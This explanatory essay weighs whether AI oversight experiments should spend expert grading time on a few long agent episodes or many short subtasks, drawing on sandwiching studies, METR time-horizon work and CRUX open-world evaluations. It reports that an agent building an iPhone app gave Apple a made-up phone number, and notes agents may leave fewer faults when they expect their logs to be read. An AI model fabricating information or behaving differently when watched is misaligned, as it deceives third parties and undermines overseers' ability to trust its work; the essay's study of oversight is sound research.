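# Few Long Episodes or Many Short Subtasks: Spending Expert Time in AI Oversight Research

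## What an oversight experiment measures and why expert hours run short

Scalable oversight is the study of methods that let people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided, or lack the resources to judge in full. Testing such a method requires correct answers to compare with, and on hard work usually only an expert can supply them. Experts are few and careful grading is slow, so researchers have to choose how to spend the experts' time. They can spend it on a handful of the long jobs that AI agents (AI systems that plan and act through software tools over many steps) now carry out, or on many more short tasks.

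### Sandwiching and the 2022 experiment

The usual design for such tests predates today's agents. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching, in which a model is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts use an oversight method to get reliable work out of the model, without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts grade the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, and they may not consult clinicians or textbooks.

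The handicap is meant to reproduce the position everyone will be in if models come to outperform the best experts, with a capable but untrustworthy assistant and no sure way to tell when it is wrong. In the experiment, however, someone can find out afterwards whether the assistant was wrong.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a research programme with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust their approach until they believe the model is doing the task well. The experts then compare the model's behaviour with that of one trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers change the oversight method and repeat the inner loop, so each new version requires another round of expert grading.

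Their own experiment was much smaller than that. It used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY tests comprehension of short stories of about 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes, so that participants could not finish the story and had to lean on the model. Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions while chatting freely with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, then a different 100 without it. Average accuracy, in per cent, came out like this:

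| | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participant with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with an unreliable assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone, beating the assistant by roughly ten points. But the participants were overconfident. When their weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Some had accepted false claims that sounded plausible because they knew too little to check them.

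There are two reasons to be cautious about the numbers. The researchers showed participants the right answer after each question, which a real overseer would never see. They also dropped one person from each group who had scored far above the rest unaided (84% and 89%) and had beaten the model, because such a person no longer counts as a non-expert for this purpose. Bowman and colleagues listed both points and did not think their results justified trusting the chat method with more capable systems.

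A different shortcut matters more for the question of expert time. Both question sets came with answer keys, and the researchers used those for grading in place of live experts. That is sensible for a first attempt, but it works only where somebody has already written down the answers, and nobody has an answer key for a week of original software work.

Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert steers a model that is writing a product requirements document, the specification a software team builds from. An expert evaluator takes no part in the writing and judges only how well the document matches what the user wanted.

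### The work has become longer

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. Two months later, the nonprofit evaluator METR updated its own measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the title adds that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news account of the update, cites The Information for the figure that recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about one work week.

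An agent that can finish a task does not necessarily finish it most of the time. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. All of these figures describe agents, so they indicate how much work there is to judge and how often it may need correcting, but not how well anyone judges it.

Some of that work cannot be checked automatically. Faisal describes a new METR task in which models designed evaluations for METR's research. Staff had to score the designs by hand, and they found none good enough to use.

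Reading everything an agent did is not an easy solution either. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) notes that a long run can be too large and complex for a user to follow. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) says that people cannot check runs of hundreds of steps as fast as agents now produce them.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents at work. Much of the developers' oversight took place before the agent wrote any code. They limited what it could touch, drafted plans with it, and broke large jobs into chunks that they could test one at a time. They rarely watched the agent while it ran. Afterwards they reviewed its output, often using shortcuts. Several assumed the agent had followed its plan, or took passing tests as proof that the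 code was right. Others skimmed for anything odd, and some just trusted the model when working in unfamiliar areas.

The developers' complaints help explain the shortcuts. Developers found it slow to read code they had not written, and each time the agent fixed something, they felt they had to review everything again because it might have changed other parts of the code. One reported that after 30 minutes or an hour the agent "starts doing random things".

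The study is small, 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and it did not measure whether the developers' judgments were correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge the most important limitation here, which is that participants delegated relatively small tasks, making live monitoring optional and later review easier. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, more than a year before the systems described above. These developers kept oversight manageable partly by delegating small tasks, so their experience is a poor guide to what happens when someone delegates a job of several days without splitting it up.

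### Episodes, and two sorts of short task

An *episode* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the final result. Its *trajectory* is the record of the agent's actions, tool outputs and messages during that attempt. For example, if someone asks an agent to reproduce a published data analysis, the episode is the whole attempt, however many hours it takes, and the trajectory is the log.

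A researcher can get something shorter to grade in two ways. One is to take a piece out of a longer episode, such as the stretch in which the agent cleaned the data, and have people judge it separately. This is a *cut subtask*. The other is to write or find a data-cleaning exercise that was short from the start and isn't part of a longer episode. This is a *standalone short task*. The two may look much alike and take equally long to grade.

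A subtask cut from a long task keeps that task's material, which a standalone short task lacks. This includes the agent's earlier decisions, its half-finished files and any mistake it made two hours earlier and has built on since. An example in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* shows why this can matter. A directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost for good. Whether it is safe to change a directory depends on what is in it and whether a copy exists elsewhere. Someone grading a cut subtask may be able to learn this from the surrounding material, but a standalone exercise on tidying up files has those facts only if its author included them.

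To cut a subtask from a long episode, someone has to decide where it begins and how much of the earlier trajectory the grader sees. A tight cut may leave out the decisive fact. So although a cut subtask is closer to the long episode in its material, it is not a smaller version of the same task.

By these definitions, the questions in Bowman and colleagues' experiment were standalone short tasks. Strictly speaking, so were the chunks of work that developers handed out in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study, because no agent attempted the whole job in one go. The codebase around each chunk did, however, supply some of the context that an exam question lacks. Neither source contains evidence about cut subtasks, and a good result on standalone tasks may not carry over to them.

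### What the grades are for

An *oversight protocol* is a specified procedure for judging AI work. Examples include unaided review, review with AI-written critiques, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. An *expert grade* is an expert's verdict on a piece of work. Experts can be wrong, but researchers treat their grades as the correct answers when scoring an overseer because no better standard is available.

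Researchers collect expert grades for at least three purposes, and people arguing about long and short tasks often misunderstand each other because they have different purposes in mind.

Researchers may want to estimate an overseer's accuracy, which is the share of verdicts that match the expert grade. The 75.4% for assisted participants on MMLU is one such estimate. To be useful for long episodes, the estimate has to be close to the overseer's actual accuracy on them. If an overseer is right 90% of the time on half-hour pieces but 60% on whole episodes, the 90% figure misleads anyone about to deploy that overseer on whole episodes.

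When comparing two protocols, researchers need an accurate measure of the gap between them, even if the individual scores are off. Access to the assistant raised individual accuracy by about 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY, and those gains are what matter to someone choosing between assisted and unassisted review. If short tasks made both protocols look ten points better than they are on long episodes, the comparison would still be correct because the errors would cancel. They would not cancel if length hurt one protocol more than the other. For example, a critique method that works well on a page of code might stop helping when the fault lies in how two distant parts of a project fit together.

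The third purpose is to discover kinds of failure that nobody had listed beforehand. Averages help little with this. Bowman and colleagues learned that people accept confident falsehoods partly by reading the exchanges between participants and the model, and one clear transcript is enough to identify such a problem. Discovery depends on whether the material allows the failure to occur and whether the person looking has enough time and context to recognise it.

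Two statistical terms help keep these purposes apart. The *standard error* of an estimate is roughly how far it tends to fall from the true figure because of which items happened to be sampled. It is large if another random set of tasks would probably have given a very different accuracy, and more independent items make it smaller. *External validity* is how far a result holds outside the setting where it was measured, for example whether accuracy on five-minute questions predicts accuracy on five-day projects.

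Researchers can estimate a standard error from the data they already have, but to check external validity they need some data from the other setting. With a very large sample of short tasks, they can estimate short-task accuracy almost exactly and still be as uncertain as before about long-episode accuracy.

### An illustrative budget of 400 hours

Suppose a research team has 400 hours of expert time. An expert needs 8 hours to grade a long episode properly and half an hour to grade a subtask, so one episode takes as much time as 16 subtasks. If the team used all its hours on one type, it could get expert grades for 50 long episodes (400 ÷ 8) or 800 subtasks (400 ÷ 0.5).

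None of these numbers comes from a study, and real grading times will vary a good deal by field. The half hour also has to cover any background the expert reads before grading a subtask cut from a longer episode. If that reading takes another half hour, the 800 grades become 400. The overseers' time and the cost of running the agents are extra.

Some 2026 studies avoid the shortage by using a strong AI model in place of the expert. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies the case in which people could judge the output, but only a small amount of it. In one experiment, a small model learns to write 1,000-word stories and Claude Opus 4.1 plays the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes 1,000-word plans for alignment experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 grades them. One of the paper's methods for reducing expert grading still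 used about 3,000 expert grades on the stories, and it recovered at most 35% of the improvement available from training directly on the expert's scores. At the half hour per grade assumed above, 3,000 grades would take a human 1,500 hours, nearly four times the example budget.

The substitution makes such experiments feasible, but it assumes that a method that works with the strong model's verdicts would also work with a human expert's. Ye and Benton acknowledge that their model expert simplifies actual expert preferences. The assumption is harder to accept for long episodes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* observed in September 2026 that no existing benchmark had measured whether any model can locate failures in long, realistic trajectories. A team that wants a model to grade its 50 episodes would first need human experts to grade some of them.

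## Why many short subtasks give more precision per expert hour

With 400 expert hours, the team in the example can grade 50 long episodes or 800 half-hour subtasks. The larger sample is the main argument for subtasks, and it is a good one. To see how much precision it adds, assume for now that an overseer is right 70% of the time on both kinds of work. This assumption sets aside transfer bias, the average gap between short-task and long-episode results, which grading more subtasks cannot reveal.

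### What sixteen times as many grades buy

Each of the overseer's verdicts either matches the expert grade or doesn't. If the true accuracy is p and the team samples n independent tasks, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the 95% margin. If the team reran the study many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the results would fall within that margin of the true accuracy.

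If an overseer's measured accuracy is 70% over 50 episodes, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 0.065, and the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points. The overseer's true accuracy could be as low as 57%, not much better than a coin flip, or as high as 83%. Using 800 independent subtasks, 16 times as many, cuts the margin to a quarter, about 3 points, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

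Comparing two protocols is harder, since both scores carry error. These are illustrative margins in percentage points, with both protocols at 70%:

| | 50 episodes | 800 independent subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one protocol | 13 | 3 |
| Difference, each protocol tested on a separate half | 25 | 6 |
| Difference, both protocols tested on every item | 12 | 3 |

A 25-point margin of error is too wide to be much use. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the assistant raised individual accuracy on MMLU by about 18 points. An effect of that size is large, but a study with 25 episodes per protocol could easily fail to detect it.

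The last row shows an improvement that takes little extra effort. One expert grade can serve both protocols if different overseers judge the same item, and chance in which items are sampled then affects both scores alike. The row assumes that exactly one protocol gets the right answer on 20% of items, and more disagreement would widen the margin of error. Anyone who grades long episodes should probably pair them this way. Pairing helps both designs about equally, though, so the subtasks keep their fourfold advantage.

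The gap matters most for claims of high reliability. At 95% confidence, an overseer who makes no mistakes on 50 episodes could still have a true error rate of nearly 6%. With no mistakes on 800 independent subtasks, the upper limit falls below 0.4%. Supporting a claim that the error rate is under 1% takes about 300 tasks without a mistake, which is 150 expert hours if each task takes half an hour and 2,400 if each takes eight hours.

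The score from a large sample also depends less on which tasks happened to be included. In a study of 50 episodes, each one counts for two percentage points, so three episodes in a field the reviewers know well can move the score by six points. Three such subtasks out of 800 would move it by less than half a point.

### Clearer answers and cheaper checks

An expert can usually say with more confidence whether a function handles empty input than whether a two-day data analysis is sound. Grading errors shrink the measured differences between overseers. Suppose the expert is wrong at random one time in ten. An overseer with a true accuracy of 70% would then score 66%, and a real gap of 20 points between two protocols would shrink to 16. The team would need over 50% more tasks to detect the smaller gap equally well. If long episodes attract more grading errors than short subtasks, the 50 episodes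 give even less precision than their number suggests.

The advantage disappears, of course, if a tight cut has left out the fact that settles the answer.

Short subtasks make it easier to check how reliable the grades are. With another 100 hours, the team could get a second expert's opinion on 200 subtasks or on 12 or 13 episodes. If the experts agree 85% of the time, the team could estimate their agreement rate to within 5 points from the subtasks, but only to within about 20 from the episodes. Replicating the results also takes less expert time. Another laboratory could grade 100 independent subtasks in 50 hours and have a margin of error of 9 points, which is smaller than the original team would get from 400 hours of episodes.

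### Building a long judgement from short ones

So far the subtask has served only as a unit of measurement that takes little expert time. An older idea is that people could also assemble a long judgement from short ones. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a scheme in which a person answers a hard question by putting smaller questions to copies of themselves, each of whom can do the same, so that nobody has to handle more than a small piece. Ought, a research nonprofit, named the general idea *factored cognition* and tried it out on people.

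If factored cognition works, overseers could combine 16 half-hour verdicts into a verdict on an eight-hour episode. Their job would then be to judge short pieces, so short tasks would be the obvious ones to grade.

In one of Ought's experiments, programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles. Each had about ten minutes and then left code and notes for a stranger to continue. The programmers solved some of the puzzles this way.

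*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes another experiment, one closer to oversight. The researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. They showed each participant a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument. Participants caught some bad arguments by spotting an implausible step. But they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and the researchers considered the method brittle even for arguments of a few steps.

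That is weak support for judging multi-hour agent work in pieces, because small error rates build up. Suppose a reviewer wrongly flags 5% of sound pieces, and one flag is enough to reject an episode. If the errors are independent, a flawless episode split into 16 pieces would pass only 44% of the time (0.95^16). Requiring two flags raises this to 81%, but an episode with one serious fault in a single piece can then pass. Choosing a good rule for combining the verdicts is hard without understanding the whole episode.

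The sampling argument doesn't depend on factored cognition working. A team can compare two protocols on 800 subtasks without combining the verdicts into judgments of whole episodes, provided the protocol that does better on subtasks also does better on whole episodes.

### When the subtasks resemble one another

The 3-point margin requires 800 independent subtasks. If the team cuts 16 from each of 50 episodes, the 800 subtasks won't be independent, because pieces of one episode share an agent, a codebase, a subject and often a mistake. A reviewer who doesn't understand the statistical method in one piece will probably struggle with the next, so the second verdict adds less information than a verdict on a new episode would.

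The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between episodes rather than within them, and it equals the correlation between two outcomes from the same episode. When ρ = 0, pieces of one episode are no more alike than pieces of different episodes, and when ρ = 1, an overseer who gets one piece of an episode right gets all 16 right.

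The *design effect* is the factor by which this clustering inflates the variance of the average. With m subtasks per episode, the variance of the sum of their outcomes consists of m variances plus m(m − 1) covariances, each ρ times as large as a variance. This makes it 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the outcomes were independent, so the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of subtasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative.

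With m = 16 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4. The 800 subtasks count as 200, and the margin doubles from about 3 points to about 6. For two protocols on separate halves, it doubles from 6 to 13. The result depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | Design effect | 800 subtasks count as | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 800 | 3.2 |
| 0.05 | 1.75 | 457 | 4.2 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 200 | 6.4 |
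| 0.5 | 8.5 | 94 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 16 | 50 | 12.7 |

Even at ρ = 0.5, the subtasks give more precision than the 50 episodes. But cutting more pieces from the same 50 episodes soon stops helping. At ρ = 0.2, the effective sample can never exceed 50 ÷ 0.2, or 250, however many pieces the team cuts, and 16 pieces per episode already bring it to 200. Taking fewer pieces from more episodes works better. Four pieces from each of 200 episodes would count as 500 independent tasks, with a margin of 4 points, but the team would have to run the agent four times as often and the expert would have four times as many backgrounds to learn.

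Verdicts also cluster by reviewer. Suppose five people judge 160 subtasks each and the team wants to know how overseers in general would do. A correlation of just 0.02 between verdicts by the same person gives a design effect of about 4, before any clustering by episode. With ten episodes per person, the same correlation gives a design effect of 1.2. The effect is larger in the short-task design because each reviewer gives many more verdicts. The team can fix this by recruiting more reviewers.

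### The hours that go into cutting

The simple calculation also leaves out the work of dividing long episodes into subtasks and checking that an expert can give each one a definite grade, and some of that work requires an expert.

Suppose it takes four expert hours per episode, half as long as grading the episode outright. Fifty episodes then take 200 hours, which leaves 200 hours for 400 grades, or eight per episode. At ρ = 0.2, these are equivalent to 167 independent tasks, for a margin of error of 7 points. The team has half as many grades as before, but the margin has grown by less than one point because most of the lost grades duplicated information in the others.

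So preparation cancels the gain in precision only if it takes many hours. In this example, that happens at seven and a half hours per episode, which leaves time to grade only one piece of each. Preparation could plausibly take that long, because an expert may have to read most of the trajectory to confirm that a piece comes with everything a grader needs, and that takes nearly as long as grading the episode.

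Standalone short tasks don't have to be cut from longer episodes, but someone has to write them, and results on tasks written from the same template are correlated, just as results on pieces of the same episode are.

### METR's shortage of long tasks

The best-documented case of too few long tasks is METR's task suite. It measures agents rather than overseers, but the sampling problem is the same.

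*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimates how long skilled people take on each task, mostly by timing them, then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

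The first suite had 170 tasks, only 14 of which would take a person eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the total to 228 and the number of long tasks to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the old suite gave a horizon of 289 minutes, with a 95% interval from 110 to 1,268. The new suite gave 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, so the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR still described its intervals as very wide. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest.

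An oversight study with the same numbers of episodes would give similarly imprecise estimates. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error would be 24 percentage points with 14 episodes and 16 with 31.

The improvement didn't last. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could set an upper bound on its estimate. That estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take the 12 hours literally because the suite had few very long tasks and their human times involved guesswork. Cotra now works at METR. A colleague there, Joel Becker, told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task might have produced an estimate of 8 or 20 hours instead of the 14.5 Becker remembered (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

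Better statistics cannot fix this. In a March 2026 technical note, METR tried a range of reasonable curves and found that they lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The choice of tasks often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction, and METR ranks it as the most important source of error. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model had done very well.

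METR's 228 tasks also cluster into about 80 families of similar tasks, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight. To compute a confidence interval, it resamples families, then tasks within them, then attempts. An oversight team that cuts episodes into subtasks could do the same by resampling episodes first, then the subtasks within them.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found strong clustering at the lowest level as well. When an AI attempted the same task several times, the attempts all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Separate rows in a spreadsheet may therefore not be independent evidence. These figures don't estimate ρ for overseers, however, because repeated attempts at one task should resemble each other more than different pieces of an episode do.

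### The "14 samples" complaint and METR's answer

In December 2025, the essay *How to game the METR plot* objected that public debate about AI relied too heavily on 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range where the best models' horizons were in 2025. These are different from the old suite's 14 tasks of eight hours or more. Only six of them lasted two to four hours, and most of those six were cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks and none of the six longer ones, and its horizon was 59 minutes. One or two more successes would have raised it noticeably, and a company could train for the tasks because their topics were public.

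The essay's author also suspected that METR's choice of curve had produced the exponential trend, but largely dropped the point after a METR employee replied with a different curve that gave the same trend. METR did concede the criticism about the number of tasks. One of the original paper's authors put the tasks' limited number and range near the top of a personal list of reasons why people overrate time horizons.

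In a longer post for METR, that author explained why the suite was so small. Writing tasks and timing people on them were extremely expensive. The team preferred a few good tasks to many poor ones and did only enough work to establish the long-run trend, which doesn't require a precise figure for any one model. In the same post, the author estimated that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length bracket, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. That matches the figure of 300 calculated above for a clean record, while METR has 31 tasks in its top bracket.

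Timing people on long tasks is difficult partly because it is expensive. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, as Lee calculates, and few experienced programmers can take weeks away from their jobs. METR also can't make a long task by joining short ones, because its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A proper long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

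In May 2026 METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian thought in October that it would be hard to go beyond that. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November adds tasks estimated to take humans much longer, as well as more open-ended ones. METR's Matt Putz still expects it to be difficult to establish trends on hard-to-verify work.

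Estimates of how long tasks take humans remain a weak point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the intervals around time horizons widen by 14% when they include the uncertainty in those estimates. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, which is consistent with METR's own account that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

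METR's trouble supports the case for large samples, but it doesn't show that the extra tasks should be short. The suite already had plenty of short tasks, and the main reason the interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed was the addition of long ones. Results on short tasks affected the estimate for long tasks only through the fitted curve, and they could make that estimate less accurate. In one check, METR changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better.

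## Why a few long episodes can show what short tasks miss

Grading subtasks, no matter how many, can't show how much an overseer's accuracy differs between subtasks and whole episodes. Some mistakes also can't happen until more than half an hour into the work. Both facts favour long episodes, but most of the people who have argued from them were working on other problems, such as measuring what agents can do or labelling data to train them.

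### The argument for long, messy tests

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), contains the fullest argument for studying a few long episodes. In what they call an *open-world evaluation*, researchers give an agent a long job in a realistic setting, such as running a small shop, and study a handful of runs closely instead of averaging over many.

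They criticize benchmarks, the large sets of automatically graded tasks that developers use to compare models. Benchmark tasks must be specified precisely, and developers can train for whatever they can specify precisely, so scores may rise faster than usefulness. Benchmarks also leave out many of the complications of real work, such as vague instructions and other people's systems. Scores can also understate what an agent can do. An agent that could do the job may fail because it can't pass a website's check for human users, and nobody can step in to help on hundreds of tasks. The longest jobs also cost too much to repeat that often. For example, Claude agents once built a C compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, at a cost of about $20,000.

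Kapoor and colleagues argue that researchers need a large sample only to measure average performance. Someone who wants early warning of the best an agent can do needs a few attempts with generous resources. In oversight, that reasoning suits a team looking for the worst faults that can get past a reviewer. A team measuring the reviewer's accuracy needs an average, so the argument is no reason for it to prefer a small sample.

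There are five criteria for an open-world evaluation:

- The agent works in a real setting, with live users or services.
- The job would take a person days or weeks.
- There is one task, or very few.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the skill under test.
- The researchers rely mainly on a close reading of the logs, and less on a single score.

The criteria are loose, and no single one is decisive. The C compiler counts even though the agents built it in a closed environment. An oversight team could also use only some of the criteria, for instance by grading 50 long episodes in a closed environment and reporting a percentage.

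### An app in the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX to run such tests regularly. In the first, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers kept the programming easy because they were more interested in the certificates, forms, privacy policy and review.

The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it within about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had decided.

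It made two errors. It lost track of login credentials that the researchers had given it, and a person had to help. It also gave Apple a made-up phone number when it could have asked for a real one. (People stepped in four other times, because of Apple's rules or faults in the set-up.)

The invented phone number is the better argument for studying whole episodes. Apple approved the app despite the number and a sound switch that did nothing, so a study that recorded only whether the agent got the app published would have counted the episode as a success. The researchers discovered the invention only in a later round of review. They had told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and they think this may have encouraged it to invent the number. A short exercise with a similar form could catch the same behaviour, but only if its author thought to include a field that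 the agent couldn't honestly fill in alone.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that long episodes have several limitations. Other researchers can't repeat a run exactly, and the internet changes, so next year's test won't be the same. Judging the work takes experts and time. Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and even a careful reading will miss things. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent did by itself, and one success shows that a result is possible but not that the agent can achieve it reliably.

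The paper's most awkward concession for an oversight team is that results may vary more from run to run than from agent to agent. The essay version of the paper concludes that such tests are no use for comparing agents' accuracy. A team that tried two oversight protocols on a few episodes each would have the same trouble comparing them. Kapoor and colleagues present their tests as a complement to benchmarks and suggest using them to find out what new benchmarks should cover.

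They also study capability rather than oversight. They told the agent that they were testing it, reasoning that success shows ability whether or not the agent knows about the test. They accept that telling the agent would be a more serious problem in a test of alignment, where a model might behave well because someone is watching. It could also be a problem in an oversight experiment, since an agent that expects people to read its log may leave fewer faults for them to find.

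### Failures that take days to appear

CRUX's second study set a much harder task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions. They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

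The agents handled nearly all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their worst failures were spread over the whole project. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, although each finished with more than half its model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents mostly added caveats. A second run of one question using GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures.

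Someone grading half an hour of this work would probably have seen a competent experiment. They could not have recognised that it was the wrong experiment to be running by then without knowing what the agent had abandoned on the first day and how much time was left.

The study also contains a little evidence about AI overseers. A review agent that saw only the finished draft never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and mostly gave a "Weak Reject" where the experts rejected the work outright. An outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

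Kirgis and colleagues can't tell from this whether the review agent recognised bad work or would have rejected anything, because both papers deserved rejection. They would have needed at least one good paper to tell the difference. They could manage only two papers because each review took days of work by people who knew the exact question. Those reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The core team, some of whom are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent, warn that their views could have influenced the design and the interpretation. Any study carries that risk, but it is harder to average out when the researchers have picked only two cases.

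### What a very small sample can prove

A single episode can show that a problem occurs, but it is poor evidence of how often. If a reviewer misses a serious fault in a study's only episode, that disproves the claim that such misses never happen, but the 95% interval for their rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Two studies by METR show how a small sample can expose a problem and a larger one can then measure it.

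In METR's August 2025 *Research Update*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real jobs from two large open-source software projects. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each job. METR first scored the agent's code with automated tests that the maintainers had written and the agent hadn't seen. The code passed 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

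METR then picked one attempt per job at random and read 15 of the 18 before running out of time. The project could not have used any of the 15 as submitted, including the four that had passed the automatic tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had problems such as bad formatting. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission usable.

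That was enough to show that code can pass the tests and still not be ready to use, but not to show how often this happens. Zero out of 15 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of ready-to-use code of up to 18%, and zero out of the four that passed is compatible with a rate of just over 50%. METR's original chart gave the zero a confidence interval from zero to zero, an error METR later acknowledged. The result is also limited because METR did the reading itself instead of asking the maintainers, and because both projects have very high standards.

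Seven months later, METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI submissions, covering 95 tasks and five models, and 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. They weren't told which were human. They approved only 68% of the human solutions, so METR adjusted the AI scores for this. After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half the AI submissions that passed the tests weren't good enough to accept.

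The small study found the gap, and the larger one measured it. But the finding can't be credited to the length of the tasks, because METR compared two ways of grading the same work, and the gap also appeared in the larger study, where the human solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with over 500 in the first. METR warns that the two studies are not strictly comparable. Together they support thorough grading more than they support long episodes. They also concern agents' code and automatic tests, so they don't show how well human overseers judge anything.

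When a fault cannot occur in a short task, only long episodes can reveal it. Suppose a fault occurs in 5% of long episodes. A study of two episodes has about a 10% chance of including it, and a study of 50 has a 92% chance. If the fault never occurs in half-hour subtasks, a study of 800 of them has no chance of including it. Even a study of 50 long episodes has about a 60% chance of missing a fault that occurs in 1% of such episodes.

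### Fewer and more expensive labels

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that people could understand any particular action an AI takes if they investigated it for long enough, but the AI takes far too many actions for that. Shlegeris considers this case more central than the one people usually picture, an AI whose actions no human could understand. Developers then have to decide how much human time to spend on each action, and better oversight methods let them judge it equally well in less time.

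How much developers can spend on each label depends partly on how many labels they need. A *label* here is whatever the oversight process produces for training, such as a reward or a preference between two actions. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn more from each label, the best approach might be to collect "many fewer and much more expensive labels" than developers do now, and asks for research on the trade-off between quality and quantity.

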